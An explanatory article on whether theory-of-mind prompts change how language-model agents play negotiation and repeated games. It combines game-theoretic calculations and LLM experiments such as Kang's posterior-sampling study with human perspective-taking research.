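# Theory-of-mind prompting for language-model agents: does telling a model to infer its counterpart's goals change how it plays?

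## What the instruction says and the games used to test it

A theory-of-mind prompt tells a language model to work out what another party wants, has, believes or will do before it acts. For example, a software agent buying a used bicycle for its owner might be given the advert, the most the owner will pay and a request to get a good price. A theory-of-mind prompt adds an instruction to list the seller's likely goals, resources and interests before making an offer. The agent might then write that the seller is moving house, may have one other enquiry and cares more about a quick pickup than about the last ten dollars, and make its offer with those notes in its context. Researchers have mostly studied whether such prompts change what agents do, and who gains if they do, in simple games where they can count what each side ends up with.

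A language model is a program that continues the text it receives, called the prompt. The user or experimenter can put rules, history, instructions or anything else in the prompt. The model becomes an agent once somebody connects its output to actions, so that "I offer $180" counts as an offer. In *From Passive Delegates to Strategic Negotiators*, Hua, Huang and colleagues (2026) describe such agents as delegates, which act on a user's preferences when negotiating with a counterpart (a seller, a recruiter, another user's agent) whose aims may conflict with the user's.

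The term "theory of mind" comes from psychology, where it means the ability to attribute beliefs, wants and intentions to others and use them to explain or predict their behavior. *NegotiationToM* (2024), a benchmark of negotiation dialogues, applies much the same definition to machines. Using the term for a language model doesn't require deciding whether the model has anything like a mind, since the experiments only concern what it writes and how it plays.

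Chain of thought is reasoning that a model writes out before its answer, often because the prompt contains a phrase such as "let's think step-by-step". This reasoning may or may not mention the counterpart. A theory-of-mind prompt is in effect a chain-of-thought prompt that tells the model to reason about the counterpart. An agent that plays better with it may therefore have benefited only from writing more. Ruling this out requires a control arm, a condition identical except for the ingredient being tested.

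### The wording of the prompt

The most literal version consists of questions about the counterpart's state of mind. Yadav, Lan and colleagues (2025) print theirs in full in *Effects of Theory of Mind and Prosocial Beliefs on Steering Human-Aligned Behaviors*. Two agents have ten dollars to split, and before each move the agent has to write what it thinks the other player's beliefs, desires and intentions are, in that order. These headings come from the belief-desire-intention model, an older scheme for designing software agents, in which beliefs are what a party takes to be true, desires are what it wants to happen, and intentions are what it is going to do. The bicycle buyer's list of goals, resources and interests is similar but uses different headings.

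The other player never sees these answers. The agent then gets a second message requesting its offer, with a reminder to base it on the earlier reasoning. That reminder is the only link between the description and the offer. The agent never has to write how the other player would respond to a particular split, or how a guess about that player's desires should affect the number it proposes. The same prompts also use "beliefs" for the character that the experimenters assigned to each player (greedy, fair or selfless), so an agent asked about the other player's beliefs is partly being asked to guess its character.

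Predict-then-act prompting asks the agent to name the option it expects the other player to choose next and then pick its own, without asking about that player's goals or beliefs. In *Playing repeated games with large language models*, Akata, Schulz and colleagues (2025) used this prompt with agents playing a two-option game for ten rounds. They call the method "social chain-of-thought", which later papers often shorten to SCoT. *Position* (2024), a critique of theory-of-mind benchmarks, makes the prediction harder to overlook by repeating it in the second question, which asks the agent which option is best given that prediction.

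Predicting the next move doesn't require an agent to know the reason for it. After a run of Js, an agent can expect "J again" with no idea what the other player wants, and that expectation is of little use once circumstances change. The prediction also covers only one move. Kang (2026), in *Reasonably reasoning AI agents avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably*, calls this reasoning myopic because the agent picks the best reply to the next move in each period and ignores how that reply will change the counterpart's play in later rounds.

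Hua and colleagues use a longer sequence. At each decision the agent writes down its current belief about the counterpart's preferences or private situation, then its own action, then how it expects the counterpart to react to that action. This is more useful for haggling than a general forecast of the counterpart's next move, because the bicycle buyer needs to predict how the seller would respond to a particular offer, such as $180.

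The order may be a weakness, though. Because the forecast comes after the action, the agent could write that the seller will probably walk away and still send the offer. The sequence doesn't require it to compare forecasts for two or three offers before choosing one, but a model might do so unprompted.

"Zero-order theory of mind" means different things in different papers. Yadav and colleagues use it for introspection, where the agent answers belief, desire and intention questions about itself. Their "first-order" prompt asks the same questions about the other player, and a combined version alternates between the two for six questions in all. Other papers, including *Adaptive Theory of Mind for LLM-based Multi-Agent Coordination* (2026), use the number for depth of reasoning about the partner. On that kind of scale, a zero-order agent models nobody, a first-order agent reasons about what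 the partner thinks or wants, and a second-order agent reasons about what the partner thinks about it. A report that "zero-order agents did better" could therefore mean either that self-reflection helped or that ignoring the partner did. "Self-focused prompt" is a safer name for Yadav and colleagues' introspective prompt.

### From a guess about the counterpart to a better move

For any of these prompts to improve play, the agent has to infer what the counterpart wants, predict what it will do, and choose an action that uses the prediction. In a dialogue from *NegotiationToM*, two campers are dividing packages of food, water and firewood. One camper first infers that the other wants food most, then firewood, then water. By the fourth round, it has revised this to firewood first and food second. It would still have to predict whether the other camper will give up food in return for all the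 firewood. To choose well, it would then have to propose that trade instead of the division it was already going to propose.

Inference, prediction and action can each fail while the others succeed. Inference fails when the agent attributes its own preferences to the counterpart without evidence, which is called projection. An agent may also know that the other camper wants firewood but misjudge how long the camper will hold out for it. Or it may predict correctly and then make its habitual move anyway, which is called the belief-action gap. An instruction to list the counterpart's desires directly addresses the inference and leaves the prediction and the choice of move to the model.

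*Do Large Language Models Have a Planning Theory of Mind?* (2025) builds this separation into a persuasion game called MindGames. The participant must persuade another agent by choosing which information to disclose to it. In the "revealed" condition, the participant already knows the relevant facts about the agent's mental states and only has to choose information that suits them. In the "hidden" condition, the participant must first draw out those facts in conversation. Comparing the two conditions shows whether a participant struggles to use knowledge of another mind or to acquire it.

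An agent that correctly infers its counterpart's goals may still make the same move it would have made without the instruction, because in some games one option gives the best result whatever the counterpart does.

### The games

The prisoner's dilemma is the standard example. Two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. In the version that Akata and colleagues used, each player gets 8 points if both cooperate and 5 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 10 and the other gets 0. A best response is the action that earns a player the most points given a belief about what the counterpart will do. In a single round of this game, defection is the best response whether the player expects the counterpart to cooperate or defect. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies from which no player gains by changing only their own. Mutual defection is a Nash equilibrium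 in this game, although both players would score higher if both cooperated. Kang treats Nash equilibrium as a minimum test of stability because, outside it, at least one player could do better by changing strategy.

Battle of the Sexes is a coordination game in which the players prefer different outcomes. In the traditional story, a couple want to spend the evening together, but the wife prefers football and the husband prefers ballet. If they choose the same event, the one who prefers it gets 10 points and the other gets 7. If they choose different events, neither gets any points. Both going to football and both going to the ballet are Nash equilibria, so each player's best choice depends on what they expect the other to do. Over many rounds, the pair can also alternate between the two events, which is fair and avoids rounds where neither scores, provided that each of them notices the pattern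 and follows it.

A language model plays these games as text. Akata and colleagues turned each cell of the payoff table into a sentence like "if you choose this and the other player chooses that, you win so many points". They added a line for each past round and ended by asking which option to choose. They labelled the options J and F and left out the football and the ballet, so that the model's choices would not depend on associations with the words. Each model receives its prompt separately, chooses, and then receives the updated history for the next round.

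In the ultimatum game, a proposer suggests how to divide a sum of money, and a responder then accepts or refuses. In the classic form, a refusal ends the game and both get nothing. Yadav and colleagues instead gave players ten dollars to divide over up to five rounds. The proposer made a new proposal after each refusal until the fifth, which left both with nothing. The responder therefore loses little by refusing early, and the refusal gives the proposer some evidence about what the responder will accept.

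Price haggling brings in private limits. The reservation value is the value of walking away, and a party should refuse any deal worth less to it than that. For a buyer this turns into a highest acceptable price, and for a seller into a lowest one. Suppose the bicycle's seller will not go below $200 and the buyer will not go above $260. Any price in between leaves both better off than no sale. Hua and colleagues score a buyer in their Marketplace task by the portion of this range that it captures:

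buyer's score = (260 − price) / (260 − 200)

At $215 the buyer gets 0.75 and the seller gets 0.25. Another of their tasks uses Craigslist classified ads and replaces the two private limits with the buyer's target price and the listing price. Its score measures how far the buyer talked the seller down towards the target, which isn't quite the same as how much better the deal is than walking away.

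Joint value is the sum of what a deal is worth to each party. In the bicycle sale it is $60 at any price in the range, because the seller loses every dollar the buyer saves. Knowing the seller better can help the buyer get a larger share of the $60, or can prevent a bad guess from ending the talks without a deal, but it cannot increase the total.

Multi-issue bargaining is different in this respect, because the parties can trade things that they value differently. In Hua and colleagues' campsite negotiation, two campers divide three packages each of food, water and firewood, and a package is worth 5, 4 or 3 points to a camper depending on that camper's private ranking. Suppose one camper ranks food first and firewood last, the other has the reverse order, and they split the water two packages to one. If each takes all of their own favourite, the joint value is 42 points. If each takes all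 of the other's favourite, it is 30, and both are six points worse off. Their job-interview task allows the same kind of trade on a larger scale, with a worker and a recruiter settling salary, weekly holiday, position, workplace and company from roughly ten thousand possible contracts. Some negotiations, including those simulated in *Mind or Message?* (2026), also contain an issue on which both sides want the same thing, and an agent that assumes a conflict over everything can bargain that issue away for no reason.

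The Pareto frontier is the set of deals in which neither party can do better without making the other worse off. The 30-point campsite deal is not on it, since swapping food for firewood would help both campers. The 42-point deal is on it. So is the deal that gives one camper all nine packages, for 36 points against zero, because giving any back would lower that camper's score. Pareto efficiency does not measure how the parties divide the value, and a delegate that raises the joint value does not help its own user if the counterpart collects the whole increase.

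## What theory predicts about when the instruction should matter

Working out what a counterpart wants can raise a player's payoff only if some of the possible answers would change the player's move. We can therefore make some predictions about a game before any language model plays it. The calculations below assume the player cares only about its own points or dollars and chooses the move with the highest average payoff, given its beliefs.

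### Four small calculations

Take a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, with the same points as before, and let p be the chance that the counterpart cooperates. The two options pay:

cooperate: 8p

defect: 10p + 5(1 − p) = 5 + 5p

Defecting earns an expected 5 − 3p points more than cooperating, which is at least 2 points whatever the player believes. If a theory-of-mind prompt does make agents cooperate more in this game, better prediction can't be the reason. Perhaps writing about the other player's wishes leads an agent to give them some weight. An agent that counted each of the counterpart's points as half a point of its own should cooperate whenever p is above 5/9, so its forecast could then affect its choice. But the prompt would have changed the agent's goal, which its user may not have asked for.

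In Battle of the Sexes, a player scores 10 if both players go to its preferred event, 7 if both go to the other event, and 0 if they go to different ones. If q is the chance that the counterpart goes to the player's preferred event, going there averages 10q points and going to the other event averages 7(1 − q). The preferred event is therefore the better choice when q is above 7/17, or about 41%. A player with no idea what the counterpart will do (q = 50%) should choose it, and evidence that raises q to 90% wouldn't change that. Evidence that lowers q to 30% would, because the preferred event then averages 3 points and the other event 4.9. If the counterpart really does pick each event half the time, a player that always foresaw the choice would average 8.5 points, compared with 5 for always going to its preferred event.

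The player needs to predict where the counterpart will go, and the counterpart's preference doesn't determine that. Suppose the husband and wife both receive a theory-of-mind prompt. The wife reasons that her husband prefers ballet, expects him there and goes to the ballet. The husband reasons the same way about her and goes to the football. Each has inferred the other's preference correctly, but they end up at different events and score zero.

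Suppose that in a single-offer ultimatum game over $10, half of responders accept $2 and the other half need $4. Offering $4 always succeeds and leaves the proposer with $6. Offering $2 leaves $8 but succeeds half the time, so it averages $4. The proposer should offer $4 unless more than three-quarters of responders would take $2. A proposer that could tell the two kinds of responder apart would average $7, and the extra dollar would come entirely from responders who would otherwise have received $4. But if a proposer that had been offering everyone $2 learns that half of them need $4 and raises its offer, both sides gain, because half of its offers had been rejected.

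Yadav and colleagues' five-round version weakens the case for inference, because the proposer can make offers to learn what the responder will accept. It can offer 2, then 4 if refused, and average 7 without modelling the responder. This works as long as the responders who would settle for 2 don't notice that refusing gets them 4. Noticing this takes second-order reasoning, because the responder has to consider what the proposer will conclude from a refusal.

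Both sides gain most when they can trade issues they value differently. Suppose two parties are settling two issues, worth 70 and 30 points to one of them and 30 and 70 to the other. Splitting both issues down the middle gives each party 35 + 15 = 50. If each takes the whole of the issue it values more, each gets 70. To find this deal, each party needs to know only which issue the other values more, not the exact points. Projection makes the deal hard to see, because a party that assumes the other shares its priorities will expect a refusal when it asks for the whole of its favourite issue.

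The better-informed party can also use this knowledge to gain at the counterpart's expense. If the counterpart would accept anything that gives it at least 50, the informed party can take all of the issue it values most and two-sevenths of the other. This deal is still on the Pareto frontier, but it gives the counterpart exactly 50 and the informed party about 78.6.

### Bargaining with a counterpart that draws conclusions

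Most of these calculations treat the counterpart as a fixed probability, but a real counterpart may also learn from the offers it receives. *Negotiating with other minds* (de Weerd, Verbrugge and Verheij, 2015) simulated that case in a bargaining game called Colored Trails to measure how much each order of reasoning helps. Its players were programs with explicit formulas for their beliefs, though language-model agents bargain in a version of the same game in *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (2026).

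Two players start at the centre of a board of 25 coloured tiles, each holding four coloured chips. Players use up a chip of the matching colour each time they step onto a tile. Each player has a goal tile at least three steps away and earns 100 points per step towards it, 500 more for reaching it and 50 for every unused chip. Before moving, they bargain over the chips. They take turns to accept the last offer, make another or walk away, and both lose a point each round. One player may be a white chip short while the other has three to spare, so a trade can often help both, but neither knows the other's goal.

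A zero-order agent learns only which kinds of offer tend to succeed, such as giving two chips for one, and adjusts its estimates as the counterpart refuses offers or makes its own. A first-order agent calculates what a given trade would be worth to the counterpart for each tile that might be the counterpart's goal. When the counterpart proposes a trade, the agent can rule out every goal for which that trade would be useless. A second-order agent allows for the possibility that the counterpart is interpreting its offers in the same way. In one of the paper's illustrations, one offer rules out five possible goals for the agent that makes it, while another rules out only two. A second-order agent may choose the more revealing offer, the less revealing one, or one that misleads.

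De Weerd and colleagues expected each additional order of theory of mind, up to the second, to raise an agent's own score. They ran ten simulations of 1,000 games for each pairing, and first-order agents did worse than expected. Two zero-order agents usually found useful trades, but each earned more by adjusting its offers more slowly than the other, and the talks failed if neither adjusted. A first-order responder prevented that failure because it could work out what would make a deal acceptable, so it conceded. It got a small share where it might have got nothing, but most of the benefit went to the zero-order agent, which did best by repeating its demand and waiting.

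Some first-order agents did even worse because each agent assumed that its counterpart learned at the same speed as it did. A slow-learning first-order agent therefore expected the other side to repeat itself endlessly, and when it had the opening move, it walked away without making an offer.

Second-order reasoning gave no additional benefit against a zero-order agent, which doesn't use offers to infer anyone's goal, but it helped a great deal against a first-order agent. The second-order agent typically got the larger share, regardless of who opened or how quickly either agent learned. Because the first-order agent treated offers as evidence of goals, the second-order agent could use its own offers to show which chips it needed and let the first-order agent put together a trade that suited both. It could also exaggerate the value of the chips it already had. Two second-order agents divided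 the gains about equally.

The extra reasoning did not reliably increase the agents' combined score. The best-matched pairs of zero-order agents gained over 400 points together, more than any pair of second-order agents, partly because second-order agents spent early rounds on offers they expected the counterpart to refuse. The extra reasoning did make outcomes more stable. Zero-order agents that each pursued their own score gradually became more stubborn and eventually stopped making deals, whereas for second-order agents the learning speed that was best for the individual was also best for the pair.

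In the second half of the study, 27 students each played 24 games against the programs, eight against each order. They outscored the zero-order agent by 60 points, lost to the first-order agent by 50 and roughly tied with the second-order agent. Although the first-order agent beat the students, its deals with them tended to be the furthest from the Pareto frontier. Deals with the second-order agent tended to be the closest. The students' offers also looked more like second-order reasoning when they faced a second-order agent, even though nobody had told them that the agents differed. These comparisons are a little shaky because each kind of agent came with its own set of eight boards, which may explain some of the differences.

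First-order reasoning seems to help only a little because there are many rounds. In an earlier version with a single offer per game, the same researchers found that first-order agents did get more for themselves than zero-order ones. With several rounds of offers, a zero-order agent can learn by trial and error, like the proposer who opens at 2 dollars. Their follow-up, *Higher-order theory of mind is especially useful in unpredictable negotiations* (de Weerd, Verbrugge and Verheij, 2022), is consistent with this, since trial and error works poorly when the situation keeps changing.

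Most theory-of-mind prompts call for first-order reasoning. It is very uncertain whether language-model agents behave like these programs, but if they did, such a prompt would help an agent close deals with a stubborn counterpart on the counterpart's terms. To get a better share from a more perceptive counterpart, the agent would have to consider what its own offer reveals, and few of the prompts call for that.

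### Predicting a move and predicting a strategy

Predict-then-act prompting, which Akata and colleagues tried in repeated games, asks the model only to forecast its counterpart's next move. Kang (2026) analyses an idealised player that, in every round, identifies the counterpart's most likely move and plays the most profitable reply. Kang proves that if all players in a repeated game do this and all learn to forecast the course of play, then from some round onwards they play a Nash equilibrium of the single-round game in every round.

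The proof assumes that players choose without randomness, so there is always one true next move to forecast. It also assumes that they start with a "grain of truth", meaning that no player initially gives zero probability to something that can happen. A classic result about Bayesian learning then guarantees that each player's forecasts come to match events. Once a player gives the true next move a probability above one half, its top guess is correct and its reply is a best response to what the counterpart does. When this holds for every player, the round is an equilibrium.

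The theorem doesn't establish how long this takes or which equilibrium the players reach. In Battle of the Sexes, they could settle on either event or alternate between them. In the prisoner's dilemma, the only single-round equilibrium is mutual defection, so even two perfect predict-then-act players should end up defecting permanently.

Cooperation can still be worthwhile if the counterpart rewards it later. In Kang's version of the dilemma, mutual cooperation pays 3 each and mutual defection pays 0, while a lone defector gains 5 and the other player loses 5. Suppose that the game continues after each round with probability δ, and that the counterpart cooperates until the first defection and then defects forever. Cooperating throughout is worth

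3 + 3δ + 3δ² + … = 3/(1 − δ)

and defecting now is worth 5 with nothing to follow. Cooperation is at least as good once δ reaches 2/5. At δ = 3/4 it is worth 12 against 5.

A predict-then-act player gets this wrong even with a perfect forecast. It predicts cooperation, compares 5 for defecting with 3 for cooperating, and defects. A longer record of the counterpart's moves wouldn't help. After fifty rounds of mutual cooperation, a counterpart that cooperates unconditionally has the same history as the unforgiving one and will make the same next move. But against the unconditional cooperator, defecting in every round is worth 20 at δ = 3/4 and cooperating is worth 12, so the best move is the opposite one. The two counterparts differ only in how they would respond to a defection that hasn't happened yet. An agent can only take that into account if it has a belief about the counterpart's strategy,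 meaning a complete rule for what to do after any history.

Kang's second main result is about players that do have such beliefs and use a method called posterior-sampling best response. A player keeps a list of strategies that the counterpart might be using and updates the probability of each after every round. It draws one strategy at random according to those probabilities and plans the rest of the game as if the counterpart were using it. Acting on a single draw lowers the player's payoff when it is unsure, and Kang shows that the loss is at most the chance that two independent draws would disagree. For a player that is 90% sure of one strategy and gives 10% to another, this is 1 − 0.9² − 0.1² = 0.18, on a scale where payoffs run from 0 to 1.

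As the uncertainty shrinks, so does the loss, and play comes arbitrarily close to an equilibrium of the whole remaining game. This requires that the counterpart's true strategy be on the list, and that the history eventually rule out every listed strategy that would call for a different plan. The second requirement is demanding. For example, no amount of mutual cooperation distinguishes the unconditional cooperator from the unforgiving player, and the strategy lists for which Kang verifies the requirement leave the unconditional cooperator out. An agent negotiating with a stranger has no guarantee that these requirements are met.

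The result doesn't promise cooperation either. Two players who defect forever, whatever happens, are also in equilibrium in the repeated game.

### Three methods on Qwen 3.5-27B

Kang tested these ideas on Qwen 3.5-27B, a small open model, in five repeated games. Two were Battle of the Sexes and the prisoner's dilemma, and the other three came from economics. In Promo, two brands choose between a regular price, a promotion and a price war, and they do best by taking turns running promotions. In Samaritan, a helper decides whether to help a recipient, who decides whether to work or shirk. In Lemons, a seller chooses high or low quality and a buyer chooses whether to buy.

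In the base arm the model named its move directly. In the predict-then-act arm it first named the move it expected from the other player. The posterior-sampling arm went through a longer procedure in every round:

1. The model reads the rules, the history and a menu of named strategies, and replies with one name as its guess at the counterpart's strategy.
2. A separate program treats that guess as true for the round and simulates the coming rounds for each strategy that the agent itself could follow.
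3. The program averages the simulated payoffs and selects the strategy with the highest average.
4. The agent plays the move that this strategy prescribes now. Once the round is over, the model guesses again with the longer history.

Two copies of the model, both using the same method, played each other 20 times per game. Each run lasted at least 200 rounds, and Kang scored rounds 190 to 200. On the more lenient measure, a round counted as a success if the two moves fitted either a single-round equilibrium or the cooperative pattern for that game. All three arms scored 100% in all five games, except that the base arm scored 0% in Lemons. This measure is easy to meet because, in each of the four games with two options per player, two of the four possible outcomes count as a success.

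For the harder measure, every prompt described one cooperative pattern and told the model to strongly expect the other player to follow it. The score was how often play matched that pattern. Posterior sampling scored 100% in Battle of the Sexes, Promo and Lemons and 99.5% in the other two games. The base and predict-then-act arms scored 0% in every game.

Kang attributes these zeros to short-sightedness, which makes sense for four of the games but doesn't explain Battle of the Sexes. In that game, as Kang notes in the appendix, following the pattern is the best reply in each round taken alone. Even a short-sighted predict-then-act agent should have followed the pattern if it expected its counterpart to do so. Either the model didn't turn the description into the right predictions or it didn't act on them, and we can't tell which from the scores.

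In another experiment, Kang removed the payoff table from the prompts, so players could learn what outcomes were worth only from noisy private payoffs. The figures are percentages of the scored rounds.

| Game | Any equilibrium: base | Any equilibrium: predict-then-act | Any equilibrium: posterior sampling | Described pattern: base | Described pattern: predict-then-act | Described pattern: posterior sampling |
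|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Battle of the Sexes | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 78.6 |
| Prisoner's dilemma | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 0.0 | 15.0 | 72.7 |
| Promo | 100.0 | 70.9 | 100.0 | 0.0 | 3.6 | 75.9 |
| Samaritan | 69.1 | 60.0 | 90.5 | 5.0 | 4.5 | 79.1 |
| Lemons | 94.5 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 10.0 | 5.0 | 75.0 |

Posterior sampling kept most of its lead, though a program helped it by estimating the payoffs from a list that contained the true values. Asking for a prediction first didn't help in Promo and Samaritan, where that arm settled into an equilibrium less often than the base arm. The base arm's score in Lemons rose from 0% with the payoff table to 94.5% without it, which is hard to explain and suggests that the original zero was partly due to the details of the prompt.

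That zero matters because Lemons with known payoffs is the only case where the prediction step clearly improved on the base arm under the lenient measure. The buyer's decision in that game does depend on a belief about quality. A high-quality purchase gains the buyer 3 and a low-quality one loses 1, so buying is worthwhile only if the chance of high quality is above one in four. The seller only has to compare payoffs to see that low quality earns more in any single round, whatever the buyer does.

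The experiment can't show whether an improvement comes from thinking about the counterpart or from thinking at all. In the base arm, Kang switched off the reasoning that Qwen normally writes before it answers, so the model had to name a move straight away. The predict-then-act arm added a forecast of the other player, but in the second question the model also had to imagine the outcome of each of its own options and compare them. A base arm with the built-in reasoning left on would have helped separate the two effects.

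The comparison with posterior sampling has a different problem, which is that the model never chooses a move in that arm. It picks a name from a list, with a strong hint about which name to expect, and ordinary software does the planning. The near-perfect scores are good evidence that a belief about the counterpart's whole strategy can sustain cooperation when something reliable acts on it, but much weaker evidence that a model would plan as well if a prompt merely asked it to consider that strategy. Because both players always used the same method, the scores also don't show whether an agent that reasons this way would outscore one that doesn't.

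## Experiments that gave people the same instruction

Psychologists gave people much the same instruction before anyone gave a theory-of-mind prompt to a language model. The instruction draws on a skill they call perspective taking, which means working out how a situation looks to another person, including what that person thinks and is likely to do. They distinguish this from empathy, an emotional response to the other person that usually involves concern. For example, a buyer can work out that a seller needs money quickly without feeling sorry for them.

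### A gas station and a job offer

Galinsky, Maddux and colleagues (2008), in *Why It Pays to Get Inside the Head of Your Opponent*, tested both kinds of instruction on MBA students. In the first negotiation, a buyer and a seller discuss the sale of a gas station. The buyer's highest price is below the seller's lowest, so they can't agree on price alone. But the seller will need a job after an upcoming sailing trip, and the buyer needs managers to run the station. They can settle on a lower price plus a job, but only if these needs come up in conversation.

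Only the buyers' instructions varied. Buyers in one group were told to take the owner's perspective while preparing and negotiating, to try to understand "what their interests and purposes are in selling the station", and to imagine what they themselves would be thinking in that role. The empathy group was also told to take the owner's perspective, but to imagine feelings instead of thoughts. The control group was told to focus on their own role.

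Of the 25 pairs with a perspective-taking buyer, 19 reached a deal (76%), compared with 15 of 28 in the empathy group (54%) and 9 of 23 in the control group (39%). The gap between perspective taking and control is unlikely to be due to chance, but the gap between perspective taking and empathy could be. Sellers rated their treatment highest with empathizing buyers, at 6.3 out of 7, compared with 5.7 with perspective takers and 5.0 with controls.

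Giving the control buyers an instruction was a good idea because it meant both groups had something extra to think about. But an instruction to focus on one's own role may itself do harm. In an earlier study with the same exercise, Galinsky and colleagues gave no such instruction, and 24 of 35 pairs (69%) reached a deal, which is much closer to the perspective takers' rate than to the controls'. Those students had a week to prepare, which may explain their success, but part of the gap in the later experiment could come from control buyers doing worse than usual. Another group with a neutral instruction would have helped settle this.

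We also can't tell how the instruction worked, because nobody asked the buyers what they thought the seller wanted. A buyer could hardly deduce the seller's sailing trip from the price of the gas station, so it seems more likely that the perspective takers asked more questions or paid more attention to the answers. This explanation fits the earlier study, in which students filled in a questionnaire about how often they consider other people's viewpoints. The buyer's score predicted whether the pair reached a deal, but the seller's did not. Galinsky and colleagues suggest that the buyer has to draw out the seller's plans and see why they matter. In Akata and colleagues' games, an agent chooses between J and F and can't ask its counterpart questions.

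In the other negotiation, a recruiter and a job candidate had 30 minutes to settle eight issues. They wanted opposite things on two issues and the same thing on two more. The remaining four allowed trades. For example, the bonus was worth up to 4,000 points to the candidate and 1,600 to the recruiter, and vacation time was worth the reverse. The best deals had a joint value of 13,200 points. This time only the recruiters' instructions varied.

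| Recruiter's instruction | Pairs | Recruiter's average | Candidate's average | Joint value | Pairs that reached the maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own role (control) | 26 | 5,515 | 5,446 | 10,961 | 12% |
| Empathy | 27 | 5,092 | 6,619 | 11,711 | 22% |
| Perspective taking | 20 | 6,220 | 5,930 | 12,150 | 40% |

The best-supported result is that perspective taking raised joint value by 1,189 points over the control instruction. Galinsky and colleagues also conclude that perspective takers won more for themselves, but the evidence for this is weaker than it looks. Their comparison of the recruiters' scores adjusted for the candidates' scores. The two scores add up to the joint value, so with the candidate's score held fixed, any increase in joint value appears as a gain for the recruiter. The adjusted comparison therefore largely repeats the joint-value comparison. Without the adjustment,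 perspective-taking recruiters scored 705 points more than control recruiters, a gap of only about one standard error, which chance would often produce.

In the empathy group, candidates scored 1,173 points more than in the control group, a difference of about two standard errors, while the recruiters who had received the instruction scored 423 points less. An agent that responded to a theory-of-mind prompt in the same way would get its user a worse deal.

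### Reactive egoism

Epley, Caruso and Bazerman (2006), in *When perspective taking increases taking*, found that considering other people's views can make people behave more selfishly. One experiment, which Epley describes in *Be Mindwise*, simulated a dispute about cod fishing. Four people each represented a different fishing group. Any one group would do better by catching as much as it could, but the stock would collapse if they all did so. They spent 25 minutes discussing a fair solution, and each then reported how much their group would catch the following year. Some participants first had to consider how much each of the others would think it fair to catch. They behaved more selfishly than participants who simply decided on a figure, and their fish stocks collapsed fastest.

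In another experiment, participants divided high-quality chocolate chips for a cookie-baking contest. According to the Program on Negotiation's *When we expect selfish behavior*, people who had thought about everyone's fair share said they deserved fewer chips than people who had thought only about their own, but then took more.

In a competitive setting, thinking about other people makus expect them to be selfish, so we become more selfish ourselves. Epley and colleagues call this reactive egoism. Their companion chapter, *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly of Perspective Taking in Groups* (2006), attributes the effect to cynical theories about how others will behave. The effect was weaker in cooperative settings.

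As in a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, predicting what others will do makes no difference to a fisher who wants only the largest possible catch this year. But a fisher who is willing to hold back if the others do needs to predict whether they will, and will catch more if the prediction is pessimistic. In Epley's account, fishers overestimate how selfish the others are, so considering the others carefully makes this mistake more harmful.

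These results are compatible with those of Galinsky and colleagues. The recruiter and the candidate could both gain by finding out what the other valued. The fishers had already seen how much each group could catch, and mainly had to decide how far to trust one another. But the instructions also differed. One was about the counterpart's thoughts and interests, and the other was about what people would consider fair, so it is hard to say how much of the difference in results came from the game and how much from the wording.

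### Taking a perspective and asking for it

*Perspective Mistaking* (Eyal, Steffel and Epley, 2018) tested whether perspective taking makes people better judges of others. In 25 experiments, participants identified emotions from faces, spotted fake smiles and lies, or predicted the tastes and opinions of strangers and spouses. Some were told to take the other person's perspective. Control participants received no special instruction or could use whatever strategy they thought best. The researchers could check every guess against a right answer, usually one the other person had given.

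Across all 25 experiments, the perspective takers were less accurate by 0.23 standard deviations, although 68% of the 336 people in a separate survey expected them to be more accurate. In the first experiment, they identified the emotion in an average of 17.9 out of 24 faces, against 19.1 for the control group. Results varied between experiments, and one found a significant improvement, so the instruction may not reliably reduce accuracy, but there is no sign of a general benefit. In the first 15 experiments, the perspective takers reported trying harder to see the other person's viewpoint and generally took longer to answer, so they don't seem to have ignored the instruction.

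The instruction did reduce projection in a test designed to detect it. Participants read about a girl who puts her violin in a blue container and goes outside. Her sister then moves it to a red one. Knowing where the violin is makes people overestimate the chance that the girl will look in the red container first, and those given the instruction did this less. But projection causes errors only where two people differ. Eyal and colleagues cite an older experiment in which married couples would have predicted each other's preferences better by giving their own, so an instruction that reduces projection can also reduce accuracy.

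The last experiment compared imagining a partner's perspective with asking the partner directly. In each of 104 couples, one partner predicted how the other would rate 20 statements of opinion. Some predictors first spent five minutes writing about a day in their partner's life from the partner's point of view. Others spent the five minutes asking their partner about the statements. On average, the control group predicted 4.9 ratings exactly, the perspective takers 4.0, and those who had asked about every statement 8.6. People who asked about only half of the statements improved only on that half. Every group believed it had got between 12 and 15 right, so confidence was a poor guide to accuracy.

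Hearing the answers unsurprisingly helps, and a spouse has less reason to hide an opinion than a seller has to hide a reservation value. But the comparison suggests an explanation for the gas-station result. The task in Eyal and colleagues' experiments already required everyone to try to read another person's mind, whereas a buyer focused on their own role may hardly have thought about the seller. The instruction could have led buyers to ask questions and use the answers without making them any better at guessing. Eyal and colleagues mention two other possibilities: perspective takers may become more willing to cooperate, or they may make more use of preferences they already know.

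To choose between these explanations, an experimenter has to record what people believe about their counterpart separately from the deal they reach. Experimenters rarely do this. The review *Perspective-Taking and Reactions Toward Poor Performers in Groups* (2025) notes that researchers typically measure how intensively people take a perspective and neglect the inferences they draw.

### Later experiments

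Karbowski and Ramsza (2017), in *Imagine-Self Perspective-Taking and Rational Self-Interested Behavior*, gave some of their 404 students an instruction close to predict-then-act prompting. One player chooses top or bottom and the other chooses left or right. Left pays the second player 600 euros and right pays 500, whatever the first player does. The first player's payoffs are:

| | Other player chooses left | Other player chooses right |
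|---|---|---|
| Top | 600 | −300 |
| Bottom | 500 | 300 |

Top is the best response to left, but it is risky because the other player might make a mistake. If the other player chooses left with probability q, top averages 900q − 300 and bottom averages 200q + 300, so top is better when q is above 6/7, or about 86%.

Of the students who simply chose between top and bottom, 37% chose top, compared with 59% of those who first had to say what they would choose in the other player's position. Top was the better choice on average, worth about 33 euros more than bottom, because 90% of the second players who got no extra question chose left. The second players' best move doesn't depend on what the first player does, and asking them the corresponding question didn't significantly change their choices.

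Of the 89 first players who said they would choose left in the other position, 33 still chose bottom. They may have expected the other player to choose left and failed to act on it, or they may have been cautious, since anyone less than 86% sure that the other player would choose left should choose bottom. The euros were imaginary, and the extra question may have helped just by making students study the payoffs for longer. It also asked them to project their own choice onto the other player, which worked because left is better for anyone who wants more money. Karbowski and Ramsza connect their result with reactive egoism, but choosing top doesn't reduce the other player's payoff.

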